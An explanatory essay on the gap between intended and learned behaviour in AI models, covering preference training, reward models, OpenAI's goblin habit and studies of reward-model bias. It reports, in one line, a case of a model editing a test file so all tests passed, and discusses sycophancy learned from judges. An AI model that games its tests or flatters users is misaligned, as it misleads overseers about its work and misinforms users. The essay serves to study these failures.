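# The gap between intended and learned behaviour in AI models, and the biases preference training may reinforce

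## What the alignment gap is and how models are trained on preferences

The alignment gap is the difference between how the developers of an AI model intended it to behave and how it learned to behave. It arises because developers train a large language model rather than programming its behaviour directly. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, developers give it examples, score its answers and adjust billions of internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They choose the examples and the scores, but they find out what the model learned from them by observing its behaviour afterwards.

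Much of this shaping is preference training, in which people or other AI models judge which of two or more answers is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to specify. Most people can say which of two replies they prefer, but few could write a formula for that preference. Developers usually first use the judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer in place of the judges. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer.

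Some gaps are trivial, such as a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. A reward could favour flattery or a political slant in the same way.

### Where the gap opens

What developers want can differ from what their judges reward even before training starts. Developers want accurate and useful answers, but the instructions they write for judges leave things out. Judges also have their own biases, and Lambert names several that pass easily into the finished model: a preference for long answers, a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. He attributes sycophancy to people themselves and to what the labelling criteria often leave out, so a judge can follow every instruction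 and still favour the answer that agrees with her.

The reward model can then be wrong about what the judges prefer, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to every other answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment with Atari games that shows how serious this error can be. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new game-playing agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed.

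A policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, because the reward acts only on situations that occur in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn identical scores in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

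These failures can look alike from the outside, but they need different fixes. Better instructions for judges will not correct a reward model that learned the wrong thing from good verdicts. If training never included a blue door, improving the reward model will not help.

Older terms describe parts of the alignment gap. Leike and colleagues define the "reward-result gap" as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. The term concerns only the step from reward to behaviour and leaves open whether the reward itself was right. Causes of this gap include rewards that come too rarely and agents that explore too little.

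Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the problems of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, so it covers errors by both judges and reward models. Inner alignment means matching a trained model's own objective to the training objective, where the model itself searches among options for the one that scores best. A trained model may not search this way, so inner alignment in this strict sense covers only some of the ways behaviour can depart from the reward.

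### A formula, and its limits

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, turns the alignment gap into a quantity and derives a bound on how it grows with training:

Δ(π) = E[ r(x, y) − U(x, y) ]

Here π is the policy, x is a prompt and y is the policy's answer. The proxy reward r is the score used in training, U is the true utility of the answer to people, and E is the average over prompts and answers. If a policy's answers have an average proxy reward of 0.8 and an average true utility of 0.6, the gap is 0.2.

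This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of the term because it measures only how much the reward overrates the answers. A policy whose answers score 0.2 and are worth 0.2 has a gap of zero, even though the developers intended better answers. Overrated and underrated answers also cancel out in the average.

Δ is hard to measure because nobody observes U directly. Gaikwad accepts that in practice researchers must replace U with stronger judges, rules of thumb for a given field or later outcomes, so any measured gap is a difference between two proxies. The subtraction also makes sense only if r and U share a scale. Gaikwad restricts both to the range from 0 to 1, but that doesn't guarantee that 0.7 represents the same quality on both.

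### From raw text to a trained assistant

An example from Lambert helps explain the steps of training. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One possible answer is blunt advice to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other is warm and about twice as long. It calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one quick run-through and choosing one or two points to remember, and gives the user permission to rest.

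In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The resulting model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer the person who wrote it. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model at this stage might reply to the panicking user with more panic, as the next post in a forum thread would.

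**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only in good replies to prompts. People wrote most of the early examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed roughly 10,000 of them by Lambert's account, while the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million, most of them from other models such as GPT-4o. A model whose answers serve as examples is called a teacher model. After SFT, the policy can produce both the blunt and the warm reply, but it has not yet been trained on which is better.

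In **pairwise comparison**, a judge sees two replies side by side and picks the better one. The judge often answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a win or loss. The winner is only better than the other reply, as Lambert points out, so both can be wrong.

Suppose the judge picks the warm one. She may have liked the sympathy, the concrete advice or merely the length, and the record of her choice does not tell these apart. It takes many more pairs, in which the traits come separately, to do that. (A trait here is any feature of answers that one can count or rate, from a single word to a political slant.)

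**The reward model** learns from these records. The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the warm answer scores one point more than the blunt one, the formula predicts that judges will choose it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

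loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the warm answer scores one point higher than the blunt one, the loss is 0.31 when the judge chose the warm answer and 1.31 when she chose the blunt one. The larger loss changes the scores more. If 60 of 100 judges prefer the warm answer, the loss is lowest when that answer leads by about 0.41 points, so a modest majority preference becomes a fixed bonus for warmth.

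This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Lambert notes that the same is true of any constant. An ordinary reward model therefore has no natural zero. Gaikwad's definition needs the common scale because otherwise adding 5 to every score would raise his Δ by 5 without any change in behaviour.

In the **reinforcement learning** step, the policy generates new answers to a prompt (each one is a rollout), the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual method gives each answer a single score, so a high score reinforces the answer's warmth, its length and any odd word it happens to contain.

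Pushed without limit, a policy would drift into strange text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift and maximise:

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The starting model, normally the one produced by SFT, is π₀. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀ by averaging, over the answers the policy now produces, the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. In Gaikwad's objective, β is the optimisation pressure. A high β weakens the penalty, so training optimises more strongly for the reward, and a low β keeps the policy near π₀. Lambert, like much of the literature, uses β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse, so a high β there keeps the policy closer to π₀.

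**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** gets by without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward of an answer equals (1/β) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, and developers can put the log ratios where the scores stood:

loss = −log σ( (1/β) · [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

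Training on this loss directly raises the probability of the warm answer relative to the blunt one. The reward is now implicit in the policy's own probabilities. Gaikwad treats a DPO update as equivalent to reinforcement learning with a drift penalty when the policy is close to the starting model. A skewed set of comparisons therefore affects the policy under either method. DPO is much simpler to run, although Lambert finds that methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better.

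**AI judges** can replace people in comparing answers, sometimes using a list of written principles. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge was a version of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, that the developers had trained for judging with the HelpSteer3 method and data. It compared every pair of the policy's answers to each prompt. The developers also adjusted the scores for length and added a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality, presumably because they expected the unadjusted scores to favour long answers. AI judges are cheaper than people, but HelpSteer3 includes human comparisons, so human preferences can still influence the judge's decisions indirectly. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the feedback behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

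### How much of training still uses preferences

Some tasks can be scored without a judge, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the key or run code against tests. Developers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the programming tasks that *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes, the system compiles and runs each solution, then gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

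Lambert notes that the developers of the leading commercial models have not released full details, so the share of training that uses these checkable rewards is not public. Open models give a partial picture. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts with checkable rewards. These counts overstate the imbalance, since a policy can attempt each prompt many times, but preferences were clearly an important part of the training. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, relied more on checkable rewards. Its developers trained it with them until progress levelled off, then added preference reward models in a final round that used both.

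The chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes open models, has documented its training recipes through 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, calls training on checkable rewards the "primary training stage" and places preference training after it, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from June, describes one unified stage with verifiable rewards whose tasks include chat and safety. A compiler can't grade a chat reply, so "verifiable" is probably used loosely there. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, from October, describes training on checkable rewards and preferences together, with either an automatic checker or a reward model scoring each sample, depending on the task.

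Checkable rewards probably account for most of the reinforcement learning in recent open models, though nobody outside the companies can give a percentage for closed ones. Developers still use preferences to train what a program can't easily check, such as tone, tact and how readily a model agrees. Checkable rewards don't close the alignment gap either. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the test file so that all the tests passed.

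### What would show that training reinforces a bias

"Bias" has two meanings. In statistics it is a systematic tendency to err in one direction. Gaikwad uses the word this way for r − U, the amount by which the reward overrates an answer. In ordinary speech a bias is an unfair prejudice, such as giving worse advice to people with foreign names. A tilt towards goblins is a bias only in the first sense, because it treats nobody unfairly. Conversely, a reward model can reproduce its judges' verdicts with no statistical error and still be prejudiced if the judges were.

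To say that preference training reinforces a bias, in either sense, one has to show three things:

1. **The reward favours it.** Comparable answers to the same prompts must score higher with the trait than without it. That difference is the trait's reward advantage. "Comparable" is the hard part: the warm reply to the panicking user was also the longer one, so its higher score would not prove that warmth earned it.

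2. **Its rate rises during that training.** A slanted finished model is not enough, because the slant may come from the pretraining text or from a teacher model's examples. The count has to start before preference training and continue through it. Both findings are necessary. A trait with a reward advantage may fail to spread if the drift penalty or another reward outweighs it, and a trait may spread without any advantage of its own if it tends to occur alongside one that has it.

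3. **Developers or users do not want it.** Preference training exists to change behaviour, and a rise in politeness may be exactly what the developers ordered. For goblins this was easy to settle, and OpenAI had evidence on the other two points as well. For warmth or political caution it is harder, because developers may want what some users resent, and users disagree with each other.

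## How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. By OpenAI's count, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not consider this especially alarming at the time.

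A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions. The word could have gone from appearing in 4 answers in 100 to 11, or from 4 in a million to 11. OpenAI published no absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

The habit became much easier to notice with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 quoted lines such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and estimated that goblins or gremlins came up in over half of ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI investigated again, this time looking at where the mentions came from.

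### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT let users choose a personality for it. Behind each choice was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The one for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the difference in rates:

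(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response, if each response counts once. The absolute rates are missing, but even if every Nerdy response mentioned a goblin, the rate among other responses could be at most about 1 in 78, or 1.3%, and it was presumably far lower. Someone who saw goblins mentioned in half their chats was probably using Nerdy, or was having long or unusual conversations.

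The ratio does not show that training was responsible, because the prompt itself includes an instruction to be playful, and people who pick a nerdy chatbot may ask it about dragons more often than others do. A comparison between two models is stronger evidence. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* reproduces an OpenAI chart that breaks down the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by personality.

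| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +453% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | slightly down | below 1 |

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that Nerdy responses in GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses (78 × 1.64 / 39.8 ≈ 3.2), assuming that the figures are rates per response, that the ratio of 78 is for GPT-5.4, and that goblin mentions in the other personalities taken together rose about as much as in Default. Most of the difference between Nerdy and the rest would then have appeared between the two models. A change in training can explain that, but the Nerdy prompt can't unless OpenAI rewrote it in the meantime.

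### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that the goblins came from the part of training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

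Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely turned up more often in tasks where every answer scored well. But the 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which answers with creature words scored higher, and it doesn't measure how much higher. A dataset counts the same whether the difference was 0.01 points or 2 points. In the other 23.8%, answers with creature words scored the same or lower. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it examined, or whether people or another model supplied the judgements behind the reward. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that human feedback was probably responsible.

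It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the word itself, since an answer with "goblin" in it is probably more playful throughout. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring both versions, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction hardly affects how the word spread, because training reinforces the word along with the joke, but it matters more for the fix. If the reward favours whimsy in general, training could easily reinforce another whimsical word after "goblin" is removed.

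The reward also doesn't explain why the creatures appeared in the first place. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, so some model must have mentioned goblins before anything rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. One reader who replied to pants2 pointed to the way engineers talk about "gremlins in the machine", a short phrase that covers a lot of unpredictable behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

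### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in place, yet a third of goblin mentions came from other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The company concluded that the style had probably transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it.

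Two rates can rise by the same factor and still be far apart. If the rate in Nerdy samples rose from 1% to 10% and the rate in other samples rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, both would have grown tenfold, but the Nerdy rate would still be a hundred times higher. So the finding is compatible with the ratio of 78.

It is harder to reconcile with the chart of live use, where mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy and by less than two thirds under Default. Perhaps the training samples came from a single run, whereas the chart reflects everything that OpenAI changed between two models. Ordinary questions may also invite fewer metaphors than training prompts do. OpenAI does not discuss the discrepancy or report a control run, in which the same model goes through the same training without the Nerdy reward. A control run would have been the cleanest evidence that this reward caused the rise elsewhere. Such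 transfer isn't automatic. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and found that the habit spread widely under some prompts and hardly at all under others.

OpenAI thinks that later training then carried the habit further, in a loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain a goblin.
2. The policy produces more goblins in its rollouts.
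3. Developers reuse some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model trained on them learns the word by imitation, even where no reward for it applies.

A search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also mentioned suspiciously often, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings make the feedback loop credible, but they don't show how much it contributed, because OpenAI does not describe training a model without those examples for comparison.

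GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after its release, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI staff noticed this as soon as they began testing it in Codex. When the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn out of keyboard characters, the result looked a lot more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

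### The fixes and the argument about them

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI gave that model an extra instruction in Codex. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

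The public learned of the problem largely through this sentence. OpenAI had posted the Codex prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that the ban appeared in it twice. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduced a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He reasoned that developers usually keep such prompts minimal, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the ban.

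The four measures do different things. Retiring Nerdy removed the setting with the most goblin mentions but did not change the model. If Nerdy's users had moved to other personalities and seen goblins at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI shows a drop in GPT-5.4's mentions after mid-March and attributes it to the retirement, but this is not evidence that the model had unlearned anything.

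The Codex instruction doesn't change what the model learned either. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references. Only removing the reward and filtering the data affect what later models learn. Those are the right changes if OpenAI's diagnosis is correct, but its account doesn't include counts of goblin mentions for a model trained after both.

OpenAI presents the episode as a success for its research because the investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and fixing problems at their root, though OpenAI does not describe them. Improve the News' *ChatGPT's Goblin Glitch Traced to AI Training Glitch* (2026) sets out two readings of it. The favourable reading is that a company caught a subtle fault, traced it and repaired it, as responsible developers should. The critical reading is that an instruction in a prompt is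 only a superficial fix, and that the case raises the question of "what other subtle biases" training is building into these systems.

The critical essay *The goblins are the paperclips* describes the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". This accurately describes what OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but the company also changed its rewards and data. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. The essay argues that the story's basic ingredients are a narrow reward, a shortcut that satisfies it, and behaviour that spreads to situations where the reward never applied. People often dismiss the story because it seems to need a superintelligent machine with plans of its own. The goblin case had all three ingredients, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't depend on the model planning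 anything.

Riedl complains that companies commit a whole data centre to a training run for months, with little influence over it once it has started and little capacity to test the result, so they may discover an unwanted habit only months later. GPT-5.5 fits that description well. He expects similar problems: "This time it's goblins and next time it's something else". He thinks the company was lucky that the habit was harmless, when it might have been white supremacy or encouraging people to kill themselves.

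His warning goes further than this one case can support. The case shows that a reward meant for one narrow purpose can plausibly alter a model that hundreds of millions of people use. It does not show how often this happens, or whether a harmful trait would have passed the same checks as this harmless one. *The goblins are the paperclips* suggests that such side effects are probably much more common than the ones people notice, but gives no count.

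### Why this habit was easy to catch

"Goblin" is a rare word in ordinary conversation, so a modest number of extra mentions produces a large percentage increase. A simple text search finds every mention, and users noticed the habit without searching. The Nerdy personality also had its own prompt and reward, so OpenAI could trace the habit by dividing its traffic by personality and then checking that reward against the others. Few people would argue that a chatbot should bring up goblins when explaining unrelated subjects.

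Even so, small tests could easily miss the habit. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* describes an experiment, run just before OpenAI's explanation, in which five GPT models were each asked ten times what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. With no system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Its author took this and similar results as evidence that the habit was not an artefact of preference training. But a model that mentions goblins in 10% of its answers has a 35% chance of not mentioning them in ten answers, and the test left out the Nerdy prompt, where the habit was concentrated. OpenAI could count words across ChatGPT's live traffic, which outsiders can't see.

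Many other traits would be harder to count, even with that traffic. *The goblins are the paperclips* lists a few: how often a model uses its tools, how it formats answers, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and which framing it picks when a question is ambiguous. Unlike mentions of goblins, these traits can't be counted by searching for a word. Even with a word to search for, OpenAI took from November until after the launch of GPT-5.4 in March to find the cause of the goblins, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

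## How a reward comes to favour something nobody asked for

OpenAI found that its Nerdy reward scored creature words higher but did not explain why. Research on other traits suggests four possible causes. Judges may like the trait, or it may tend to appear in answers that are better for other reasons. The reward model may have picked up the preference in its own pretraining. And when an AI model is the judge, the reward reflects that model's preferences and any gaps in its instructions.

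### When judges like the trait

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one trait of an answer and leave the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five traits this way: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites because a comparison with the original would also pick up any general polish that GPT-4o adds. They made 100 pairs for each trait and ran them through four open reward models. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because doing so required specialist knowledge.

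The reward models gave the structured version the higher score in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People liked structure about as much, but they chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. The reward models favoured the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" to mean how often a reward model disagrees with the human majority about which of two answers is better. It averaged 39.4% across the five traits and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, so a coin toss would have predicted people's choices for those two traits at least as well. For jargon, always picking the plainer answer would have disagreed with the majority only about 21% of the time.

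Human taste therefore explains the bonus for structure, but the people in this experiment mostly disliked padding and jargon. To find out where the four reward models got their preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from their shared training data. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those majorities correspond to leads of about 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon if the answers are otherwise equal.

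If two answers differ only in how much jargon they use, a reward model that adds 0.18 points for jargon will score the one with more jargon higher every time, although the annotators were almost evenly split. This is one reason a slight preference in the data can look much stronger in the reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same effect for length, with reward models turning a mild imbalance in the data into a strong correlation between length and reward.

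The researchers also tried to repair the reward models. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had the trait, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and still labelled that answer the loser. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per trait. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary comparisons. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often reward models and people chose the trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

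Miscalibration fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, and jargon, by 17.1. It fell by 3.4 points for length, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 pairs. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Those rises could also be due to chance, but the researchers offer the plausible explanation that training against these two traits overshot, because the reward models had been choosing them no more often than people did. A developer using this repair needs to know how much of a trait people want.

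Later reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

A preference for individual words is harder to detect, because it is probably slight. Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) tested whether people prefer scientific abstracts that contain words AI models overuse, and found no significant preference. The participants seemed wary of "delve" in particular, perhaps because they had heard that it was a sign of AI writing.

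Juzek and Ward tried again with a different design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The Base version had only been pretrained, while the Instruct version had also gone through SFT and preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

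The researchers then generated new abstracts, discarded any that used the 21 most notorious AI words, and picked 30 pairs of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that Instruct used more, and the other had few. The participants came from African and South-East Asian countries because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. Of the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% favoured the abstracts with more of these words.

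That amounts to a lead of about 0.1 points for a whole cluster of words. "Nuanced" may be an exception, since the version with more of the words won only 46.6% of the pairs that featured it. The comparison of Base with Instruct also covers everything after pretraining, so some of the words could have come from SFT examples. Still, the experiment shows how a word could gain an advantage that raters would hardly notice. "Underscore" may read well in any one abstract and still irritate a user who sees it in every answer, but comparing two answers can't measure that irritation.

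Raters and reward models can also favour whole constructions. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that raters reward the phrase "rather than", and that people do so more consistently than AI judges. Four reward models also scored sentences higher with their "rather than" clause than without it, but in sentences from 2019 conference papers, the advantage over a control was clear for only two of the four. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) studies the related habit of correcting oneself for emphasis, and cautions that attributing it to preference training is still an inference. The paper compares human writing with the output of finished models, so its counts can't show at which stage of training the habit appeared.

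### When the trait comes with better answers

A trait can gain an advantage even if no judge cares about it. A judge may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness, but the reward model receives one signal with no breakdown, as Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. The model can therefore learn to reward any trait that winning answers tend to share.

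Suppose every accurate answer in the training data contains a metaphor and no inaccurate one does. The judges care only about accuracy and choose the accurate answer 88% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 2-point lead. A reward model could give both points to accuracy, both to the metaphor, or one to each. The table shows how often each version predicts that the first answer will win.

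| Comparison | Accuracy 2, metaphor 0 | Accuracy 1, metaphor 1 | Accuracy 0, metaphor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate with metaphor v. inaccurate without | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Accurate without metaphor v. inaccurate with | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Accurate with metaphor v. accurate without | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The training data contains only comparisons like the one in the top row. All three reward models fit those equally well, so nothing in the data favours the one that rewards accuracy. A simple additive model that starts with no credit for either trait would give both equal credit, because they appear in the same answers. A large network might give more credit to whichever trait is easier to detect, and a metaphor is usually easier to detect than an error.

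*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this problem in terms of causal inference. It treats the prompt and its two answers as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the judge's choice as the outcome. A reward model can learn what each trait contributes to the choice only if the data includes every combination of traits, such as accurate answers without metaphors. It needs much more data if some combinations are rare, and it can't separate the effects of two traits that always occur together, however much data it has.

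They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They simulated a judge who gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and the rest to following instructions, then varied how strongly the two scores correlated in the training data.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new data with the same correlation | Accuracy on new data with a negative correlation |
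|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell by about five points on the unfamiliar data even when the training scores had no correlation, so the confound explains only part of the fall at a correlation of 0.6. UltraFeedback's real correlation is close to that, at 0.63. But a developer who tested the reward model only on data like its training data would hardly have seen a problem, because accuracy there stayed within two points.

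A similar confound can arise when people compare answers to prompts they wrote themselves, which is how developers often collect preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialised questions and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may then reward jargon in answers to everyone else. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators chose jargon far more often in the training data they examined than people did in the team's own experiment, where only the jargon varied. This confound may partly explain the difference.

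Such confounds occur in real datasets. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines a widely used Anthropic dataset in which raters consistently preferred unhelpful answers over harmful ones. The rejected answers tended to be longer and more often contained formal language and quotations, so a reward model could learn to penalise all three.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for such shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a later version of the standard test. In the safety questions, the odds that an answer was the preferred one were 161 times as high if it was an apologetic refusal. Some of that association is legitimate, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. The associations in other sections are harder to defend. In the maths questions, a teacherly opening was a better clue to the preferred answer than correctness, and in the questions about facts, markdown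 headings were a strong clue. A reward model could do well on these parts of the test by relying on surface features.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that selecting answers by their reward can also amplify harmful biases, including sexism and brand promotion, when they accompany better answers.

### When the reward model starts out with it

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They keep most of the network and train it to output a score instead of the next token. The network therefore contains associations from its pretraining text before training on comparisons begins.

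In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the rest on Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of a question, half of them positive (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half negative (such as one about the worst thing ever). They then compared how the reward models ranked words from two lists that psychologists had validated, one for agency, meaning individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and one for communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family").

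The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, which suggests that the scores reflect something like values and not just how familiar the words are. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group would be above a random ranking from the lower group about 61% of the time.

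The two groups overlap a lot, but their highest-scoring answers differ more visibly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma reward models had an average of five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama reward models averaged 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency. The same developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, yet one gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom".

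The same pattern appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained. The researchers also trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then remained.

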